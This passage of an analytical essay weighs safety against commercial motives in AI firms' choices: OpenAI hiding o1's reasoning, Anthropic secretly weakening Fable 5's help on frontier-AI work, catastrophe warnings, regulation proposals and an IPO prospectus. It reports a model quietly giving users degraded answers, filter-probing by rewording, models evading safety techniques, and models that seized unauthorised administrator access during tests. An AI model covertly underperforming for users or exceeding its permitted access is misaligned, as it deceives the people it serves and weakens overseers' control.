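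OpenAI then listed the factors it had weighed: "user experience, competitive advantage, and the option to pursue the chain of thought monitoring". It did not explain what it meant by "competitive advantage". Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took it to mean that OpenAI did not want other companies to train models on reasoning it had paid to develop. That is probably right, because an imitator can learn much more from a worked solution than from an answer alone.

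The monitoring argument is a good reason not to train the chain of thought, but a weaker reason to hide it. OpenAI could have shown the text with a warning, although complaints might then have pushed the company to train the model to produce cleaner text. The argument also doesn't explain why developers got no summary, since a summary suitable for ChatGPT users was suitable for developers too. Fear of copying explains it, because a competitor would use developer access to collect thousands of examples automatically. OpenAI may also not have finished the feature, since it described the model as an early version.

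OpenAI's later actions support both reasons. Its *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* lists chain-of-thought monitoring among the company's layers of defence, so OpenAI did use the option it had wanted to keep. In early 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that displayed all its reasoning, OpenAI made its own summaries more detailed but still withheld the full text. That August it released gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download, and let users see their raw chain of thought. It advised developers not to show that text to the public unfiltered.

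OpenAI was therefore willing to expose raw reasoning in models it gave away, while hiding it in the stronger ones it sold. This is more likely if OpenAI wanted to protect valuable work than if it feared what the text contained, though nobody can hide the reasoning of a model that runs on someone else's computer.

Readers of the 2024 announcement knew from the first day that OpenAI had a commercial motive, and o1's users could see that something was missing. OpenAI did not say how much weight it gave each factor, but that is a small omission.

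### The limit that Fable 5's users could not see

Anthropic described its restriction in the 319-page system card for Fable 5. It has since rewritten the passage, but *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original. The restriction covered requests "targeting frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced large language models. These included work on software that trains a new model from scratch, systems that spread training across many chips, and the design of AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer such requests, but less well, and the user would see no sign of the restriction. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

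Anthropic gave two reasons. First, it was concerned about speeding up AI development, and in particular about helping other developers build equally risky systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". It said it was uncertain how severe these risks were. Second, its terms of service already forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing models. Some customers might break those terms, so Anthropic argued that a technical limit would avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

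The terms are much broader than the safety concern. The consumer terms forbid using Claude to develop any competing product, including by training AI models, with no exception for harmless models. Anthropic says such clauses are standard in the industry. They protect a business, and breaking them is not in itself dangerous.

Anthropic's launch post did not mention the restriction. Anthropic said it would discuss "each of Fable 5's new safeguards in turn", but described only limits on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When a filter flagged one of these subjects, Opus 4.8 would answer instead and the user would be told. Anthropic added that more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. Sessions affected by the hidden limit also involved no switch, so their users had good reason to think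 they were getting the full model.

The trade press repeated the incomplete list. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that the filters covered three areas. Anthropic may have thought that a limit on 0.03% of traffic was too minor for the post, but the post included other minor material, such as a video of the model playing Pokémon. The word "each" made the post misleading, and most customers would have read the post rather than the fuller account in the system card.

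### The backlash and the apology

Researchers found the passage within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the critics included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, called the policy "secret sabotage" and wrote that it greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety had been "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, said that concentrating such capabilities slows scientific progress.

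On June 10, the day after the launch, Anthropic kept the limit but said it would make it visible, like those on cybersecurity and biology. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson said.

Anthropic also explained for the first time why it had hidden the safeguard. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), it said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it must withstand people probing it for weaknesses. It said a hidden safeguard can be narrower, which let the company release the model quickly while flagging few innocent requests.

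Anthropic later added national security as a reason. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the US and its allies lead in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and that it did not want Claude to help adversaries optimise their own. Because Anthropic first gave this reason after the scandal, it is weaker evidence of what the company was thinking beforehand. Anthropic also had cause to stress its loyalty at the time, because the Department of War had labelled it a "supply chain risk" and the two were heading to court. Still, the original list of restricted work included chip design, which fits the national security reason well.

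### Anthropic's exemption for itself

Anthropic did not apply the limit to its own researchers. Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast.ai, called this "the opposite of the safe path", because the leading company would keep advancing with its best model while holding everyone else back.

A simple calculation supports him. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that a developer with full use of the best model makes progress 1.5 times as fast as one without it. After two years Anthropic will have made three years' worth of progress, whether or not it restricts anyone else. Competitors starting from the same point will have made two years' worth with the restriction and three without it. The most advanced model is equally advanced in both cases, so the restriction only widens Anthropic's lead and does nothing to slow the frontier, which was the first concern Anthropic mentioned.

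A wider lead can still make the world safer. Fewer careless developers will have dangerous models at any given time, and a company that is well ahead has time to stop and test, as Anthropic has promised to do if it has a clear lead.

Howard's alternative is also flawed, because it could still let the frontier advance. He proposed that the company with the top model should not use it for frontier research, while everyone else may, and said that the frontier would then by definition stand still. But a competitor one step behind could use the model to overtake its maker. More developers would also end up close to the frontier, which Anthropic says it fears.

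Anthropic's exemption for itself is defensible if it is more careful than the developers it holds back. But the limit depended on the subject of a request and, as far as Anthropic disclosed, not on who sent it. A careless start-up, a competitor with excellent safeguards and a university group studying model safety could all have received the same weakened answers.

Anthropic concluded in the same system card that Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, did not seem close to replacing its research staff and had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's progress. METR reached a consistent conclusion. Anthropic therefore judged the model's effect on AI research too small to cross its risk threshold, but large enough to justify restricting other people's research. Both judgements were convenient for the company, though they are compatible, since a 30% speed-up would matter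 without being a doubling.

### Why hide this limit and not the others?

The strongest defence of the policy supports the restriction but not the secrecy. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic had fully legitimate reasons not to want others building frontier models with Fable, even if safety and competition both played a part, but he considered the secrecy a serious mistake. *Behold Mythos!* objected to the restriction itself, comparing it to Microsoft forbidding developers to write competing applications on Windows. The comparison is imperfect because an engineer whom Fable 5 refuses can use another company's model, whereas few software makers could have left Windows so easily.

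Secrecy does have a technical advantage. Suppose a filter misses a forbidden request 5% of the time. Someone who sees each refusal can keep rewording the request and has a 90% chance of getting past the filter within 45 attempts. If the limit is hidden, the same person receives 45 answers and has to work out which are at full strength. For software that runs a large training job, checking could take days and cost a lot of money.

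But if secrecy works better, it is odd that Anthropic didn't use it against hackers and makers of biological weapons, whom it presumably fears more. There are three plausible explanations. Secretly weakened answers are dangerous in those fields, because a security team might believe its software had no flaws. The cybersecurity and biology filters also caught far more innocent people, and Anthropic could not have given so many paying customers worse answers without their noticing. Anthropic's own explanation is that it had spent months on the visible filters and had no equally robust one ready for AI development.

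The quick reversal makes that last explanation less convincing. Anthropic promised the visible version within the same week, though it warned that more innocent requests might be flagged. It could apparently have launched with a visible limit by waiting a few days or accepting more complaints. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, asked on launch day why there was no ordinary filter for AI research. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he described the release as a mix of reasonable safety policies and "quietly rolled-out market entrenchment tactics".

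Lambert also wrote that he could no longer trust the model in his own field. The estimate of 0.03% leaves out this loss of trust, because it covers only the requests whose answers Anthropic expected to weaken. Anyone working on language models would have had to wonder whether each disappointing answer had been weakened.

The disclosure is the best evidence in Anthropic's favour. A company that only wanted to hamper its competitors could have said nothing, and outsiders would have found it very hard to tell a weakened answer from an ordinary bad one. By publishing the policy, Anthropic warned the people it was restricting and exposed itself to the criticism that followed.

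A company acting only in its own interest might also have disclosed the limit. Many employees would have known about it, and a leak would have done far more damage than disclosing it in the system card. Anthropic had also filed confidentially to sell shares to the public just over a week earlier, which made keeping the limit secret from customers riskier. The disclosure makes the worst interpretation less likely, but it does not show whether safety or competition mattered more to Anthropic.

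### What can be inferred when motives coincide

If a company would have equal reason to impose a restriction for safety or for competitive advantage, the restriction's existence isn't evidence for one motive over the other. Its details can be more informative. Anthropic's limits on cybersecurity and biology are a useful comparison because they apply to the same model but do much less to protect Anthropic from competitors. The table uses the launch materials and two current Anthropic pages, *Refusals and fallback*, which is written for developers, and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*.

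| | Cybersecurity | Biology | Frontier language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit visible to users at launch | Yes | Yes | No |
| Limit described in the launch post | Yes | Yes | No |
| Why Anthropic now tells developers it refuses | The request could enable cyber harm | The request could enable biological harm | The request could help develop competing AI models |
| Fuller access for vetted users | Offered or planned | Offered or planned | None listed |
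| Charge for a refusal that comes before any output | No | Yes | Yes |

In the reasons it gives developers, Anthropic names the harm that a cybersecurity or biology request could cause. For language models, it names competition, cites its commercial terms and does not mention safety. A one-line description is too short for a full argument, but Anthropic still named a danger in the other two cases. It also calls the original limits "competitive use safeguards" in one system card heading, although that label may just come from the clause they enforce.

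The exemptions also suggest that competition plays a part. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* commits Anthropic to opening frontier biology capabilities to trusted users, and by September the company had a verification programme for life scientists. Anthropic lists no equivalent for developers who can show that their safeguards are good, or for academics who study AI safety. Competition easily explains this difference. Safety explains part of it, because another developer's safeguards are difficult to judge and any developer that got access would still join the race.

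The limit's narrow scope favours the safety explanation. The terms of service also forbid building coding assistants and other products that compete for Claude's customers, but Anthropic did not weaken Claude's help with those. However, developers of frontier models are Anthropic's most dangerous competitors, and a wider limit would have angered many more customers.

Suppose that such a narrow scope is twice as likely from a company motivated by safety, and that the lack of exemptions is twice as likely from one motivated by competition. Multiplying the ratios gives 2 × ½ = 1, so the two details together should not change the reader's view of the company's motive. These numbers are guesses, but they show why a long list of suspicious and reassuring details can fail to settle the question.

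A company can have both motives at once, so it matters more whether Anthropic would have imposed the limit if it had gained nothing by it. The limit cost Anthropic little. If revenue were spread evenly across traffic, the affected 0.03% would account for about $5 million of the third quarter's $17.0 billion, and users presumably still paid for the weakened answers. Restricting its own research would have been expensive, and Anthropic did not do that. The company may well have been sincerely worried about the pace of AI development, but in June it was not worried enough to slow itself down.

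When challenged, Anthropic gave up the secrecy and kept the restriction. The secrecy was driving away the engineers who buy Claude, so a company would have dropped it whether its motive was safety or holding back competitors.

The limit is still in place for Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. Anthropic describes it as covering a narrow set of tasks, including distributed training, chip design and low-level code for "certain non-standard chips". The last item fits the national security reason, but Anthropic does not say which chips it means, and the phrase could cover an American start-up's as well as a Chinese company's. According to an earlier version of its developer page, Anthropic did not charge for requests it refused before producing any output. It now charges for them in this category, to discourage people from testing the filter repeatedly. Anthropic says that the filter rarely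 flags innocent requests, and it evidently considers the visible version precise enough to charge for refusals.

OpenAI's decision to hide o1's raw reasoning is easier to judge because the company named its commercial motive at the start, so readers could discount its safety argument. Anthropic mentioned its terms against competing products but presented them as a way to keep dangerous tools from careless developers, without acknowledging that it would benefit too. It now also hides raw reasoning, and its filters block requests to reproduce it. Anthropic could still provide strong evidence for its stated reason by giving full access to competitors whose safeguards pass an outside audit. It would then lose much of the commercial advantage but keep most of the protection against careless developers.

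## Company warnings that AI could cause catastrophe

Company leaders' warnings that AI could cause a catastrophe are harder to assess than the limit on Fable 5. That limit affected one product, and its details offered some clues to Anthropic's motives, but no test can yet show whether the forecasts of catastrophe are right. In autumn 2026 the warnings led to a public dispute in the United States. Critics accused the companies of using them to advertise their products' power, distract people from present harms, or invite rules that would shut out rivals. Others complained that the companies did not take the danger seriously enough.

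### The call to slow down

In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the pursuit of superintelligence was "gambling with our lives". Days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which called for slower progress in AI capabilities. One reason he gave was that AI was speeding up work on the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other was the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of AI agents that behaved just as badly could take over the entire internet.

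Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed only to the first step and has since begun it.

According to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, replied that companies didn't need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). "I think this is becoming a panic," he said (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He also suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

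In November, Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, but he opposed a general pause (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) summarises two further proposals: a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one, and government power to block training or releases. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it to suit itself.

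### Warnings as advertising

Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) that a warning can be "*both* alarmist and advertising". He writes that AI companies have spent enormous sums on a speculative business model, and that the investment will pay off only if people use AI throughout their lives. The companies therefore have to persuade people that the technology is extraordinarily powerful, and few claims suggest more power than the ability to end civilisation. Serazio reasons that people who believe AI could do that will also believe it can handle routine office work.

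Serazio says the warnings help to sell AI "intentional or not". He does not claim that the danger is invented or that anyone planned the effect, so evidence that the warnings are sincere doesn't refute him.

Anthropic has used the dangers of AI in its advertising. *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) describes a television advertisement that opened with a burning house and then showed rows of tombstones, while a voice asked questions such as "Can AI be trusted?" Altman said he had thought it was satire.

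But Gioino thinks the approach is backfiring with the public. Airlines learned to keep any hint of danger out of their advertising, and by the 1930s they avoided pictures of mountains, night flights and maintenance work. She cites a Quinnipiac poll in which more than three-quarters of Americans said they trusted AI only rarely or sometimes. In her view, Anthropic's warnings reassure engineers, business customers and investors, who see them as a sign of diligence, but frighten everyone else. Amodei blames the public's distrust on the industry's failure to deliver enough benefits. The polls do not separate the effect of the warnings from people's other reasons for distrusting AI, so they cannot be used to tell which explanation is right.

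Anthropic's revenue and share price depend mostly on business customers and investors, so the warnings could be unpopular and still profitable. Two months after Amodei's essay, investors paid $83 a share, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion. AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reports that the price was above the expected range. The warnings evidently did not ruin the sale, but the price does not show that they helped.

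Serazio's argument fits some warnings better than others. When Anthropic said that Mythos could find and exploit software flaws, it was describing a product it sold. A warning that AI in general could escape human control advertises competitors' models as much as Anthropic's. Anthropic benefits from a general warning mainly if customers conclude that they should buy from the most careful company.

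His theory is also hard to disprove, because even a sincere warning would count as part of the sales pitch. A better test would compare sales to customers who had and had not seen a warning. Companies routinely run such experiments on advertisements, but no AI company has published one on warnings.

### Warnings as a distraction

The historian Lee Vinsel coined the term "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that inflates the technology it criticises. He was mainly describing academics and journalists who took companies' grand claims at face value and then worried about the consequences. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, applies the term to the companies themselves. He thinks they make frightening predictions in round numbers, which journalists repeat without asking for evidence. People may then suspect that the companies are hiding everyday harms such as copyright theft, bias and environmental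 damage.

This accusation is plausible because the two kinds of harm cost a company different amounts. Copyright owners can demand payment now, whereas extinction risk has no victims yet and leads to discussions of future policy, in which the company can take part as an expert.

Jones goes too far when he writes that there is no evidence of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic told investors that its models write "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly perform its research. This is part of recursive self-improvement, though the process does not yet run without people. Jones, whose essay appeared on the website of a campaign against AI, also thinks some extreme dangers are real, including rogue AI that builds biological weapons. He fears that exaggeration will make people ignore them.

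The companies have also discussed present harms publicly. Amodei mentions economic disruption in his September essay, and Anthropic covers misinformation, surveillance and opposition to data centres in its share prospectus. Regulators have stayed interested in such harms too. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over its safety claims a month after the essay appeared. The warnings may still have drawn some attention away from other subjects, but these examples are evidence against the claim that they succeeded in distracting people from present harms.

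### Rules that could shut out rivals

Writers on both the left and the right suspect the companies' motives. The conservative Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) accuses them of wanting antitrust law suspended so they can "form a cartel". Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, argues from the left that the government should regulate AI but not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raises the possibility that the companies want to "cement their market position and block new competitors".

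Regulation can protect large companies because many of its costs are fixed. If audits and evaluators cost every developer $50 million a year (an invented figure), Anthropic would spend about 0.07% of its revenue on them at its third-quarter revenue rate, while a company with revenue of $500 million would spend 10%. But few companies that small train the most advanced models, and those that want to must first find billions of dollars for chips. If a law covered only the most advanced developers, this cost would rarely stop a newcomer.

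The proposed waiting period could matter more. If Anthropic produced a new generation of models every six months, a three-month wait before each one would stretch the cycle to nine months. The table shows what would happen to a rival one generation behind, assuming nothing else changes.

| Who has to wait | Result for the rival |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Stays six months behind |
| Anthropic only | Catches up after 18 months |
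| Both companies | Stays one generation behind, which now means nine months |

A delay that binds every developer would protect the leader's position and keep it ahead for longer. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

The safety argument also requires the rule to bind every company, because a careless rival that was exempt would soon overtake the others. Amodei's support for an industry-wide rule therefore does not reveal his motive. Neither does his support for export controls on China, which hold back both a competitor and a government he considers dangerous.

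Support from rival chief executives is similarly ambiguous. It would be odd for Altman to back a scheme that helped only Anthropic, but all the leading companies could save money by competing less hard. That is why agreements between competitors to limit improvements to their products raise antitrust concerns.

Sacks is right that any company is free to slow down on its own. Amodei answers that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult without government support and that a slowdown by one company would not slow the others. This is reasonable, but it also lets Anthropic continue at full speed until someone else acts. Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is also hard to reconcile with the White House's own policy, since, according to Amodei, a White House accord on superintelligence advocated industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators.

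### The bill Anthropic circulated in private

On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill is better evidence of what the company wanted from regulation. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that safety advocates considered the leaked bill weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

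Anthropic had taken a firmer position in its public policy framework. It said that Congress should not override state law unless the federal rules were at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures, and that any doubt about a federal law's scope should be resolved in favour of the states. It listed the licensing of evaluators among the functions that a federal law might take over. The leaked bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and it would override some state laws. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

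Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. A draft can contain mistakes, and a company may privately offer a weaker bill because it thinks a stronger one cannot pass. Amodei had complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. Still, a reader of the public framework would have expected a tougher bill, and Anthropic changed course only after the leak.

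The bill also fits poorly with Sacks's argument. A company that wanted rules to keep out competitors would normally ask for heavy ones, such as expensive licences. The leaked provisions suggest that Anthropic had a more ordinary commercial interest in rules light enough for it to accept. Replacing several state laws with one federal law would also lower its costs. In November, Amodei's plan again gave the government power to block training or releases, though the leak may have influenced that.

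### Scott Alexander's defence of the companies

The blogger Scott Alexander rejects all three accusations. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), he argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

For the first argument, he cites a 2024 survey in which Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. Most were academics without company affiliations. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority.

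A survey like this can overstate concern if worried people are more likely to answer. Alexander does not give the response rate, but about 15% of the researchers invited to the 2023 round of the same survey took part. If worried researchers were twice as likely to reply as others, 50% of respondents being worried would mean that about 33% of all those invited were. That would still be many people who hold no AI shares. But the figures Alexander quotes do not compare company staff with outsiders, so they cannot show that the two groups are equally worried.

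Alexander also names people who stood to lose money by speaking out. Daniel Kokotajlo risked $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions at Anthropic. If so, that counts against Sacks's suggestion that Coxon's resignation was staged. Of the three researchers often called the godfathers of AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio now campaign about the danger, while Yann LeCun, who runs an AI company, is not worried. Three people are too few to show a pattern, but their positions do not fit the theory that the people spreading fear about AI are those with something to sell.

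Alexander's historical evidence is stronger. Amodei debated the risk of superintelligence at length in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and before he worked in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race and hoped to get AI organisations to cooperate. An adviser he hired that year proposed a coalition of laboratories that would work with an international body. The September 2026 plan therefore contains ideas that Amodei held long before Anthropic had shares to sell.

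This is good evidence that he believes what he says, but much weaker evidence about why he proposed a slowdown in September 2026. He writes that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023, when Anthropic was a small company behind OpenAI. He says he changed his mind because the models had become far more capable, but Anthropic had also moved ahead over the same three years.

The exact timing of Amodei's essay is not useful evidence of his motive, because he could have been responding to new evidence, preparing for investors or answering an embarrassing resignation. Anthropic's *Anthropic confidentially submits draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026) shows that the company began the process of selling shares on June 1. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter calling for tools to "deliberately pace" AI development, and the break-in at Hugging Face happened the same month.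 Coxon resigned just before the essay was published.

A company can also profit from a sincere belief, and Amodei intended Anthropic to do so. He calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which a company shows that careful practices help it succeed and competitors then copy them. He tells new recruits to inform the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. He says customers sometimes respond similarly. If the strategy works as he describes, Anthropic's concern about safety brings it staff and sales because the concern is real.

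Alexander's last argument, that the plots would be bad business, is harder to judge. The warnings have made Anthropic political enemies and given plaintiffs material for a lawsuit, but they may also have reassured its largest customers. A company could try such a plot even if it was bad business, though the political and legal harm makes a simple publicity stunt less likely.

### What Anthropic told investors

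Anthropic's prospectus became public on October 26, 2026, as part of its registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports that OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO, but by early December OpenAI had not released a public version to compare with its leaders' statements.

A prospectus has different legal consequences from an essay. US securities law makes a company liable to investors if its registration statement contains a material falsehood or omits a material fact, even if the error was an honest mistake. The State of AI, a news site, argues that Anthropic had been able to discuss extinction at little risk for five years as part of its brand, but that its managers had to vouch for the prospectus.

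The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's when it went public (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Risks took up 93 of the filing's 335 pages (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). SpaceX, which also develops advanced AI, devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to risks.

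The table lists the risks alongside Amodei's public statements. Its sources are Mills and Ortutay, Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, and Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*.

| Subject | Amodei's public statements | Anthropic's prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | A 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity | Advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |
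| Loss of control | AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months | AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale" |
| Safety work falling behind | Progress could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems" | Capabilities may advance faster than safety measures, which could harm the business |
| Recursive self-improvement | To be "pursued very carefully, if at all" | The core business plan, without which Anthropic would lose to its rivals (Mowshowitz's reading) |

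On the first three subjects, the prospectus is broadly consistent with the public warnings, but its language is less vivid. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems that Anthropic believes the warnings. The law punishes a company for leaving out a risk but rarely for including one that never happens, so lawyers include almost everything. Once Anthropic's chief executive had publicly given a probability of extinction, its lawyers could hardly have left the subject out. A company that privately thought the danger remote would probably have included much the same paragraph.

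Specific admissions are more informative than general warnings about risks to humanity. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed settings and viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. It also told investors that its models were getting better at evading some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline as a result". This last admission is strong evidence because it weakens Anthropic's claim to be the careful company.

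The most serious difference is in the last row of the table. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it must "close the loop" by having AI improve AI to keep up with its rivals. Six weeks earlier, the public had heard that companies should perhaps not pursue this at all. The positions can be reconciled because Amodei wants to limit the speed of self-improvement and prevent its most extreme form, not to stop using AI in research. But someone who read only the essay would not have learned how much of Anthropic's business depended on the process the essay warned about.

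In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. A prospectus is written for investors, so it describes even a catastrophe as a possible loss to the business. Chakravorti wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus for the public. The risk assessments that California now requires are the closest thing to a public prospectus, but they cover only a few kinds of catastrophe.

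### The complaint that companies understate the danger

On November 18, the day Anthropic priced its shares, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". The signatories objected that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision to drop its pledge to pause. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) reports that the signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark.

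Anthropic's critics ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. They can agree that the company's words and conduct conflict but disagree about which is wrong. A safety researcher may conclude that the company should slow down, while an accelerationist may conclude that it doesn't believe its own warnings.

The conflict of interest is real, but it does not show that the warnings are false. A company can fear a technology and still build it if it believes its competitors will continue anyway. Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Letting outside evaluators work inside the company is a useful example, because they may find something embarrassing. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* gives a less favourable example, citing a Financial Times report that Britain's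 AI Security Institute did not receive Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Anthropic, which wants outside testing to be compulsory, could have provided that access without a new law.

Six days before the Center for AI Safety's statement, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026) reports that the non-profits want a court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

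The suit means that the warnings can hurt the companies that made them, which advertising rarely does. If the companies tell the court that the danger is speculative, their opponents can quote the essays, but if they say it is serious, they will have to explain why continuing is fair to the public. They could argue without contradicting themselves that the danger is real but that a court order against five companies would not reduce it, which is close to what Amodei already says about a pause by one company. In their defence, the companies will have to say how likely they think a catastrophe is, or explain why the court doesn't need to know.
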